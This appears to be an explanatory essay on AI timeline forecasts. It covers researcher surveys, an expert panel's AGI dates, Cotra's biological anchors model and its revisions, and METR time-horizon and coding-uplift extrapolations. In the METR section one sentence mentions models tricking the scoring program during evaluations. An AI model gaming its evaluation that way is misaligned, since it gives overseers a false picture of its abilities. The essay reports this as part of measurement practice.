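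Adamczewski recommends reporting two points on the distribution instead of the median. By his figures, researchers give full automation a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The original HLMI forecast included a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and, in Adamczewski's table, a 20% chance by 2031, so the group that produced the date near 2050 didn't rule out the dates that Kokotajlo favors.

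All this makes the survey dates themselves hard to trust. Changes between surveys are more informative, because AI Impacts kept the questions nearly identical. The median date for HLMI barely moved between 2016 (2061, with 352 respondents) and 2022 (2060, with 738), but fell to 2047 in 2023. The date for all occupations moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 one. The 2023 survey drew on six venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect. Even the question format that produces later dates gave an earlier year in 2023 than the two formats combined had given in 2022. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought* is the title of the results, which suggests that the dates have moved earlier again.

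### The expert panel of spring 2026

A more recent date near 2050 comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute set up to question the same people repeatedly. Its members include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, who have top records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the eighth round, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Of those who took part, 264 experts and superforecasters had also completed the first round in the summer of 2025.

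The panel's definition of AGI is demanding. The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 human performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.

The panel's AGI milestone is in some ways easier to reach than HLMI, because it leaves out physical work, ignores up to a tenth of the tasks in each job, and allows the machine to cost more than the worker. But it requires a system that is on sale, while HLMI only has to be feasible. It also requires AI to pass the test in every profession, so falling short in just one is enough to delay the milestone. A footnote in the institute's report describes the milestone differently, as a commercial system that beats the top human performance on the vast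 majority of non-physical work tasks. This requires more skill but allows more exceptions. The forecast seems to depend on the detailed criteria rather than the footnote.

Panelists first estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. Panelists then gave dates on the assumption that this happens. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance before 2100, and their median date on the same assumption was slightly earlier, 2047.

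So 2050 is a conditional median. Multiplying each conditional figure by 80% gives the overall probability.

| By the end of | Chance, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.80 × 25% = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.80 × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.80 × 75% = 60% |

An unconditional chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 0.50 / 0.80 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, which puts the unconditional median near 2057. Superforecasters' unconditional chance by 2047 is 40%, so their unconditional median must also be later than the headline year.

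This calculation is approximate because it multiplies the medians of two separate sets of answers. In a panel of three, for example, Alice might give AGI a 95% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. Bob's figures are 80% and 20%, and Carol's are 40% and 90%. The two medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the three people's overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 47.5%, 16% and 36%, with a median of 36%. The shortcut is exact if people who think AGI is more likely this century also always expect it sooner, because the same person then gives the median answer to both questions. That plausibly describes most experts, so 2057 is probably not far off.

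### A forecast about a vote

Panelists were forecasting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does. Checking a system against every non-physical occupation would take a while, and experts can argue about a definition for years. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2045, followed by five years of argument, should answer 2050. The panel could also agree before AGI exists if most members were impressed too easily. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* described the panel as a three-year project, so it may no longer exist by most of the dates in question. Panelists are therefore probably forecasting when a similar group of experts would be convinced.

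Questions are resolved this way because AGI has no agreed test and somebody has to judge. But answers about other people's judgments are easy to misreport. The pseudonymous blogger titotal found such an error in an earlier report from the panel, in how the institute had presented a question that asked panelists to predict what their fellow panelists would later say. A panelist who expects 25% of the panel to call AI progress "rapid" isn't saying that rapid progress has a 25% chance. She may be quite sure that progress will be moderate and that a quarter of her colleagues will describe it wrongly. The institute accepted the point and revised both the report and its announcement.

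The 2026 question doesn't lead to the same mistake, because it asks for the probability of a definite event, a majority agreeing before 2100. The 80% is a real probability, but only of that vote's outcome.

In the same round, the panel also forecast what would happen before AGI. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures the longest software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the tasks take a human. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. The experts therefore expect about two decades between AI that can reliably do a day of programming and AI that meets the panel's definition of AGI. People who expect AGI by 2030 think the first will lead quickly to the second, but judging by these forecasts, most of the panel almost certainly disagrees.

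The panelists still expect AI to have very large effects before 2050. The institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on the forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, a technology of the century, such as electricity; 24% to level 9, a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and 11% to level 10, the level of the rise of humans. The top two levels add up to a 35% chance that AI will be at least as important as agriculture by 2040, while the panel gave about a 20% chance that most panelists will agree AGI exists by 2039. Part of the difference arises because the first figure is an average, which a minority with high numbers can pull up, and the second is a median. But many panelists evidently think AI can transform the world before it beats nearly every lawyer, accountant and engineer at nearly everything.

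The panel's strict definition probably explains only a little of the gap between its date and Kokotajlo's much earlier one. His AGI milestone, TED-AI, sets at least as high a standard of skill. His forecasts count an AI even if it exists only inside the company that built it, and the most recent ones assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The panel's question requires a product on the market, a limit on cost and a persuaded majority, and panelists were free to allow for regulation or war. Those differences could easily account for several years, but the gap is about twenty, which seems too long a delay for a product that so many companies would want to sell and buy.

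### Who answers, and what they know

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 replied, according to its *FAQ* about the survey's methods. Critics suspect that people who care about the future of AI are more likely to open a survey about it. AI Impacts took steps to prevent this bias and found no evidence of it when it checked which questions people skipped. That is reassuring about people who started the survey, but it isn't much evidence about those who ignored the invitation.

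With a response rate this low, the people who didn't reply could change the result a great deal. If the 15% who replied gave HLMI an average chance of 50% by 2047, and the other 85% would have given 35%, the average for everyone would be 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 35%, or about 37%. There is no evidence that the other 85% are that skeptical. But if enthusiasts are more likely to answer, the survey is biased towards early arrival. Correcting for that bias would move the field's date later than 2047, which would not support the view that 2047 is far too late.

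Dates vary with the group surveyed. In the 2023 survey, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents. In another group, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* loosely characterizes as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community, half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Survey organizers can shift the date a good deal through whom they invite, whether or not they mean to.

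A deeper objection is that AI researchers may not be good at this kind of forecasting. Knowing how to train a model is different from knowing how fast investment, chip production and the whole field will move over 25 years. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack forecasting skill, and they offer the results as one piece of evidence among several. The framing effects support the objection, because people with a settled view of when HLMI will arrive shouldn't put it twice as far away when a question gives them years and asks for probabilities instead of the reverse.

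The expert panel partly tests whether poor forecasting technique explains the experts' late dates, because it also includes superforecasters, who were chosen for their forecasting records. If technique were the reason, superforecasters should disagree with the experts, but their conditional median is only three years earlier. However, superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions that resolved within a year or two, and nobody has a record of correctly forecasting technology decades ahead. The two groups may also agree because they read the same material, including earlier surveys. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of events and found that both groups had underestimated the recent pace of AI, superforecasters more so.

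## How did estimates of computing power produce a median of about 2050?

Many experts and superforecasters drew on *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), a long report that Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, released for comment. It became the most influential calculation behind a mid-century date. Open Philanthropy used it to inform its grants, and teams in a large forecasting tournament cited it two years later.

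More capable AI has generally taken more computation to train. Forecasters could therefore estimate roughly when to expect transformative AI if they knew how much computation it required and how fast the amount people could afford was growing. Cotra explained in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that by transformative AI she meant AI that would make the world economy double every two and a half years instead of every 25.

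### How much computation would it take?

Nobody knew how much computing power was required, so Cotra estimated it by comparison with biology. Her model is usually called "biological anchors". The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Cotra's central estimate of the human brain's computing power was roughly 10^15 FLOP per second.

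One anchor is the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime. A person in her early thirties has lived for about a billion seconds, so at around 10^15 operations per second, her brain has performed around 10^24 operations. That is only a few times the computation used to train GPT-3, and Cotra doubted that it would be enough. The evolution anchor, at the other extreme, counts the computation performed by the brains of all the animals that ever lived, since evolution needed them to produce ours. That comes to more than 10^40 FLOP, nearly all of it in the nervous systems of tiny worms.

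Cotra put most of the weight between these extremes, on an artificial neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain. The computation needed to train it depends on how many examples it needs and on what she called the effective horizon length, which is how long the model has to work on each example before its trainers can tell whether it did well. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word, but it might be weeks for planning an experiment.

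Training compute = FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples

Her median estimate for the number of examples was 22 trillion. If each example takes one second, the requirement is 10^15 × 1 × 2.2 × 10^13, or about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. If each takes an hour, the requirement is 3,600 times larger, about 8 × 10^31 FLOP.

| Comparison | Weight |
|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, examples of seconds to minutes | 20% |
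| Brain-sized network, examples of up to about 12 days | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, examples of weeks to years | 15% |
| Network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| All of evolution | 10% |
| None of these, because all are too low | 10% |

Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that the last row allows for the possibility that every anchor badly underestimates the computing power required. Cotra chose the weights by judgment, and no experiment could have determined them.

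### When could somebody afford it?

Cotra then forecast how much computation a dollar would buy, how much a developer would spend on one training run, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation required. She estimated that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020, so a billion-dollar training run that year would have had 10^26 FLOP. The brain-sized network with hour-long examples would need nearly a million times as much. She expected the computation a dollar buys to double every two and a half years, spending to rise quickly from a low level and then more slowly, and better algorithms to halve the requirement every two to three years.

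For each future year, the model gives the chance that a developer can afford the computing power needed for transformative AI. Cotra's figures are about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023). Cotra thought the model would overestimate the chance of transformative AI in the first few years, because developers would also need data, testing and regulatory approval. She thought it would underestimate the chance far into the future, because by then somebody would probably have found a completely different route. Between 10 and 50 years ahead, she couldn't tell which error was larger, so she used the output as a rough forecast of when transformative AI would arrive.

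Her own median was about 2050, with a 15% chance by 2036. Others quote slightly later years for the same model. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* gives its median as 2055, then combines that estimate with surveys and with priors based on past research effort to reach an overall median of about 2060.

### Cotra's later dates

Two years later, Cotra (2022) moved her median to about 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. She now gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

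The first reason she listed was a lower bar. In 2020 she had pictured AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough. If AI made that field ten times faster, ten years of remaining work on an artificial scientist would take one year. Automating one field should also need a smaller model than automating all of them. So some of the ten-year change came from an easier milestone and isn't evidence about the speed of progress.

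Cotra had also changed her mind about horizon length. She had expected AI to need long training examples mainly so that it could learn new skills efficiently, as people do. She still saw little evidence that developers could produce this ability without a lot of computing power, but she no longer thought the first transformative systems would need it. A model trained on short coding tasks might speed up AI research without that ability. She therefore gave significant weight to a new anchor, a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain.

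Some of her other reasons were more mundane. A dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had estimated. Progress on some benchmarks had beaten forecasters' expectations, and deep learning had not stalled. She also thought that profitable AI would attract more research money, which she had left out of her simple trend lines.

Cotra also had reasons to move her estimate later. New research suggested that a model of a given size needed more data than she had assumed, and she was surprised that companies weren't selling more products based on language models, though this was before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. She acknowledged social pressure in both directions. A big revision would make her earlier work look unreasonable, but most of her friends already believed in short timelines.

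By spring 2026 Cotra was working at METR, the organization that measures AI's time horizons, and was forecasting different milestones. In a post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she defined "parity" as the point at which removing the AIs from a field would slow it more than removing all the people. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives her medians as early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production, which covers everything from mines and chip factories to power plants. Parity in AI research is close to the lower bar she adopted in 2022, so her median for roughly that milestone moved about ten years earlier in four years. Parity in AI production better matches what she had in mind in 2020.

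Even those dates may be outdated. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her January forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes many people reconsidering their timelines in November after a new METR report.

### The same calculation with measured growth

A simplified version of the model shows why it now gives an earlier date. Suppose transformative AI would take 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and the largest training run in mid-2020 used 10^23. The gap is a factor of 10^12. If effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a factor of g each year, closing the gap takes 12 / log10(g) years.

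Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the model, supplies both growth rates. It draws on a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who checked the assumptions made by Cotra and by Tom Davidson, the author of a successor model, against data from Epoch AI. The two forecasters had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold, because physical computation grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became three times as efficient. (That 3.6 appears twice is a coincidence. The forecasters' figure already included algorithmic progress of about 30% a year, which leaves growth of roughly 2.8-fold in physical computation.)

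| Assumption | Growth a year | Orders of magnitude a year | Years to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 forecast | 3.6× | 0.56 | 21.6 | 2042 |
| Measured physical computation, forecast algorithms | 4.7× | 0.67 | 17.9 | 2038 |
| Forecast physical computation, measured algorithms | 8.3× | 0.92 | 13.0 | 2033 |
| Both measured | 10.7× | 1.03 | 11.7 | 2032 |

The requirement is the same in every row, but the date moves by ten years, and correcting the algorithms alone accounts for most of that. (The first row is earlier than Cotra's 2050 partly because it keeps growth constant, whereas she expected growth in spending to slow.)

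Cotra had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image classifiers and found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a famous model from 2012, had halved every 16 months, or fallen by 0.23 orders of magnitude a year. She suspected that progress on a narrow benchmark would be faster than progress towards transformative AI, so she cut the rate to about 0.12. The measured rate for frontier AI was 0.48, about twice the rate in her source and four times her own estimate. Astral Codex Ten explains that matching AlexNet was an easy task by then, with little left to improve, while researchers at the frontier still had plenty of room for improvement.

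When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's full model, which also includes AI speeding up research, the model gave a date of 2030. Astral Codex Ten notes that this matches current opinion, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the date is right. Data since 2020 have corrected the growth rate, but nobody will know whether the estimate of the computing power required was about right until somebody trains the AI. The measured growth rate is also uncertain, because estimates of algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten depending on the task.

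The original model did not allow enough for this kind of mistake. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, pointed out that Cotra had entered key growth rates as single values rather than ranges. Her wide spread of dates came mostly from uncertainty about how much computing power would be required, and the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median.

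### Scaling laws in place of the brain

In May 2023 Epoch AI released the Direct Approach, a model based on scaling laws rather than comparisons with the brain. Scaling laws relate the computation used to train a language model to how well it predicts text. As the predictions improve, a judge needs to read more of the model's writing to tell it from a person's. Epoch estimated how much training computation it would take before the judge couldn't tell them apart over the length of a demanding piece of work, such as a scientific paper. An AI that could write like a scientist for that long could presumably do the scientist's job. But an AI trained with less computation might also be able to do it, so the result is closer to an upper limit on the computation needed than a best guess.

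The rest of the model resembles Cotra's, with newer data on spending and algorithms. Hadshar reports that the default settings give a median date of 2036 for transformative AI. The probability reaches 70% by 2050 but only 80% by 2100, so if transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2050, the implied chance of it arriving by 2100 is only one in three. Epoch's researchers presented these outputs as illustrations of what trends imply, not as their own considered views.

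Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute also tried the model with other people's inputs. In 2022 the institute had run a four-month tournament on existential risk with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and some questions covered AI spending and the efficiency of algorithms.

| Source of inputs | Algorithmic progress (orders of magnitude a year) | Growth in spending a year | Median date | Chance by 2050 |
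|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's defaults | 0.21–0.65 | 34–91% | 2036 | 70% |
| Tournament experts | 0.15–0.23 | 6–20% | 2052 | 49% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.09–0.20 | 6–11% | 2065 | 38% |

Growth in spending made the most difference. At 11% a year, the budget for the largest training run takes more than six years to double, while at Epoch's rates it doubles every one to two and a half years. Some teams had argued that training costs seemed to have stopped rising at around $10 million, or that money would no longer be easy to raise. The forecasters last changed their estimates on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

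Hadshar found that Cotra's model, given the superforecasters' inputs, produced a median of about 2080 and only a 20% chance by 2050. But the tournament's question about algorithms was about matching AlexNet on image classification, the same easy task that had misled Cotra. Even a correct answer could therefore have been far too low as an estimate of algorithmic progress in frontier AI.

The participants were even more skeptical when the institute asked them directly for the chance of transformative AI by 2070. The median answer was 3.75% among superforecasters and 16% among experts, while their inputs implied 53% and 65%. The direct question defined transformative AI as a year in which world output rises at least 15% above its previous peak, so participants may have expected very capable AI without such growth. They may also have rejected the idea that enough computation produces transformative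 AI. In either case, slow growth in computation can't have been their main reason for doubt.

### Is the brain a useful guide?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought Cotra's whole approach of estimating AI's computing needs from biology was misguided. He saw no reason why AI should need as much computation as a brain uses or evolution used, because engineers would find methods that work differently. If existing methods would take until the 2050s, he argued, researchers would probably discover better ones first, so AI would likely arrive earlier.

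Astral Codex Ten replies that the strange anchors matter less than they appear to, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. A version that keeps only the anchor for a brain-sized network, with training examples lasting hours to days, gives almost the same date. Yudkowsky was still right about the direction of the error, but it came from faster progress within deep learning, which no new paradigm has replaced.

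A narrower problem came up in the discussion of Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. The research that led her to raise her estimate of the data requirement also showed developers how to get better performance from the same computation. That should bring AI closer, but it pushed the date back in Cotra's model, because she had fixed the size of the network by reference to the brain and then estimated how much data a network of that size should have. The Direct Approach doesn't have this flaw, because it starts from performance.

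David Roodman reviewed the report in April 2020 and mainly criticized its "ecumenical" approach to its rival anchors. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* describes the usual Bayesian alternative, which is to combine two estimates of the same quantity into one, giving more weight to the more precise. That would produce a much narrower range than Cotra's weighted mixture, but it makes sense only if every anchor is a noisy measurement of the true requirement. If the anchors are competing theories, most of which must be wrong, a mixture seems better, and it keeps the uncertainty that a forecast like this should have.

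### Is computation the bottleneck?

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model added little to Moore's law, the long-running fall in the cost of computing. If affordable computation keeps growing exponentially, it eventually passes any requirement. In the example above, 3.6-fold growth a year brings even 10^40 FLOP within reach in about 2051. Astral Codex Ten replied that the forecast still has to say when this will happen, which is useful if the assumption of exponential growth holds. Nostalgebraist also objected more broadly that an elaborate model can depend on one or two weakly supported numbers, as the mistake about algorithms showed.

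Training data could run out before computing power did. Nostalgebraist estimated that about 3.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public text were available for training, far fewer than Cotra's 22 trillion examples. Developers could add video, private text or data made by other models, and the measured growth in effective compute up to 2025 suggests that a shortage of text hadn't stopped them. Cotra had also allowed about a 20% chance that scaling up the methods of 2020 wouldn't work with any realistic amount of computation.

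Her model counts only the computation used in training, but since about 2024 developers have also improved results by letting models compute for longer before they answer. According to Astral Codex Ten, this change is too small to explain a twenty-year error. Still, it makes training compute a less complete measure of progress than it was in 2020.

Physical work is another possible limit. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra says that within ten years, AI will more likely than not be able to sustain itself without people. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, drawing on his reporting about self-driving cars, gives a median estimate of 50 years.

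### What happens when spending growth slows?

Cotra's revised forecast in 2022 implied a chance of nearly 4% a year between 2036 and 2040, but only 1% a year in the following decade. She defended the drop by pointing to an expected slowdown in spending. She thought training runs would cost tens of billions of dollars by some point in the 2040s or 2050s, and it would be hard to keep multiplying budgets that large. A commenter accepted the argument but said such a sharp drop made sense only if she was confident that growth would slow around 2040.

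Forecasters now expect the slowdown sooner. In spring 2026 Redwood Research predicted that growth in computation would start to slow within about three years, as chip production or investment reached its limits, and saw early signs of this in the supply of memory chips. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* concludes that exponential growth will probably continue until 2030. The two forecasts are compatible, and both imply several more years of fast growth.

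A slowdown delays the date more when more growth is still needed. Suppose growth in the worked example falls sharply in mid-2030, to 30% a year for physical computation and 30% a year for algorithms. If growth until then had matched the 2020 forecast, more than six orders of magnitude would still be needed, and the slowdown would move the date from 2042 to about 2059. If it had matched the measured rates, fewer than two would be needed, and the date would move from 2032 to about 2038.

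But if the true requirement is 10^37 FLOP, a hundred times higher, it would be met at measured growth rates in 2034 without a slowdown and in about 2047 with one. A forecaster can therefore accept all the corrections to Cotra's growth rates and still arrive at a date near 2050 if she thinks the requirement is so high that AI companies will still be far short of it when their spending levels off.

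## How do other forecasters get dates only a few years away?

Cotra had to guess how much computing power transformative AI would need. Most forecasters with earlier dates start instead from what AI can already do. They measure it, work out how fast the measurement is rising, and estimate when it will reach a level that matters. They still have to choose that level and assume the trend will continue until AI reaches it.

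Most of these forecasts rely on the time horizon, a measurement METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of software task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a person. This length indicates how hard the task is. People often mistake it for how long an AI can work alone, but an AI that succeeds at a two-hour task usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

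### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays contractors to attempt its tasks and records how long they take. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the contractors are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. The tasks come from the same fields, and each has clear instructions and a program that scores the result. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded.

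The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Typically, about four people had attempted each task. METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate of how long they take.

METR then runs each AI on every task six times, checks for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program, and fits a curve:

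log-odds of success = α − β × log2(task length)

Here α reflects the model's general ability, and β reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Every doubling of a task's length therefore divides the odds of success by the same factor. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the odds are even, and the 80% horizon is the length at which they are four to one.

The forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Task length doubles about two and a half times from the shorter horizon to the longer, while the odds of success fall from four to one to even, so each doubling divides the odds by about 1.8. If that rate holds for longer tasks, GPT-5 has about a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

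A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks whose length matches its 50% horizon. METR found that, of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How fast the horizon has grown

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
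| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | by November 2026 | about a working week |

METR's original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, by April 2026 Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5.

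METR published its latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. A rough calculation from the table gives the same rate. A 40-hour week is 17.5 times GPT-5's horizon, which is 4.1 doublings in about 15 months, or one every 3.6 months.

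The recent values are much less precise than the old ones. METR had few very long tasks and often had to estimate how long people would need for them. As Cotra pointed out in March, the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans more than three and a half doublings, which is over a year of progress even at a four-month doubling time. Until the autumn, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The November report added much longer tasks, so part of the latest jump may come from the new tasks. An earlier revision, in January, made less difference. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error.

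A tenfold increase in task length may also not add the same difficulty everywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models moved through this easier range between GPT-4 and early 2025, so the scale may account for some of the apparent acceleration around 2024. It can't explain the growth since then, because all the later models in the table have horizons above that range.

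### What horizon would be long enough?

To get a date from the trend in time horizons, a forecaster must decide how long a horizon the milestone requires. The first version of the AI Futures Model used this required horizon to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. Kokotajlo first required an 80% horizon of three years. He cut this to one year after Opus 4.6 impressed him, though no new measurement showed that one year was right. The threefold cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his doubling time.

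Suppose today's best 80% horizon is one working day, which is roughly what GPT-5's ratio between the two horizons would imply for GPT-6 Astra. A working year of 2,000 hours is then eight doublings away. Those doublings would take 29 months at 3.6 months each, ending in spring 2029, or until mid-2031 at the old rate of seven months each. If a horizon of one working month were enough, the faster trend would reach it by spring 2028.

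In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead called this a huge weakness of the method. They didn't know what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also worried about how much people disagreed on the shape of the curve.

### Curves that bend upwards

Growth is faster than exponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before. The original timeline model behind *AI 2027* gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling took 10% less time than the last. Its authors argued that going from one-year projects to two-year projects requires fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. They also argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the curve must eventually shoot upwards.

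If the first doubling takes 4 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, the second takes 3.6 months, the third 3.24, and so on. An infinite number of doublings would then take only 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

| Doublings needed | Constant 4 months each | Each 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 months | 23 months |
| 18 | 72 months | 34 months |
| Unlimited | never | 40 months |

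The second row requires ten more doublings than the first, which is equivalent to AI starting from a horizon a thousand times shorter. The extra doublings delay the date by more than three years on the constant trend, but by only 11 months on the accelerating one.

The blogger titotal made this a central objection in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025. He argued that the curve forces an early date almost regardless of what AI can do at the start, so the measurements affected the date much less than readers would assume. He also found that the curve fitted METR's past data badly when he ran it backwards, and he thought AI 2027 gave too little justification for its shape. Lifland agreed that titotal had found real mistakes, and he corrected the model, but he still defended faster-than-exponential growth as plausible.

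I find titotal's point about the starting horizon hard to answer, because it follows from the formula. Growth could still accelerate, but by assuming this curve, a forecaster largely determines the date before looking at the data. Lifland himself had not fully trusted the model. The AI Futures Project later reported that the model's output for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, was December 2028, while his own median was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found.

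The evidence since then is mixed. When GPT-5 came out with a 25-minute horizon at 80% success, a commenter on tdo's post noted that the accelerating line in *AI 2027* reached four hours by the end of 2025. The best 50% horizon that December was only about five hours, so the 80% horizon was presumably well short of four. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. But doubling times have kept getting shorter, from seven months to under four. That could be the start of a curve that bends upwards or a single change to a faster steady rate, and a couple of years of noisy data aren't enough to distinguish the two.

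### Dating the Automated Coder from uplift and revenue

In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two more ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, one of which uses revenue. They related the leading AI developer's annualized revenue to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, and then guessed how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, or about tenfold a year. They expected growth to slow, so they used five- to sevenfold a year. At sixfold growth, revenue would reach ten times today's level in about 15 months and a hundred times in about 31. Revenue is easy to measure, but it depends on more than capability, including things like profit margins and how many chips a company devotes to its customers.

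They preferred the other method, which uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They thought it was clearer how large the uplift would be at the Automated Coder than how long the time horizon would be. They also said uplift seems to grow closer to exponentially with effective compute, so the argument about bending curves matters less. They conceded that time horizons are easier to measure.

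Their simple version tracks uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1x means that AI adds nothing. If U is today's uplift, U* the uplift at the Automated Coder, and d the time that uplift minus one takes to double, then

months to wait = d × log2((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed of 2x today, a target of 20x, and a doubling time of 5 months for the extra speed above 1x. That extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in spring 2028.

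| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Target | Wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | spring 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | autumn 2028 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 months | spring 2029 |
| 2x | 10 months | 20x | 42 months | early 2030 |
| 1.2x | 10 months | 20x | 66 months | early 2032 |
| 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | 9 months | spring 2027 |

The target matters least. Raising it to 32x, the full model's median, adds less than four months to the wait. Starting at 1.2x adds about a year, because the extra speed is then a fifth as large and needs 2.3 more doublings. Doubling the doubling time doubles the whole wait. All these dates are well before 2050, but they also assume that the trend stays exponential until the target is reached.

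There are reasons to doubt that it will. If AI did a share of the coding instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, a 2x uplift would mean that AI did half the work, and 20x would mean 95%. The last few percent are probably the hardest. The full model allows for this by letting users set how much coding tasks vary in difficulty, and it assumes that AI will eventually be able to do them all. Halstead also thought it plausible that AI's judgment and trustworthiness would improve more slowly than its technical skill, and that this would limit uplift.

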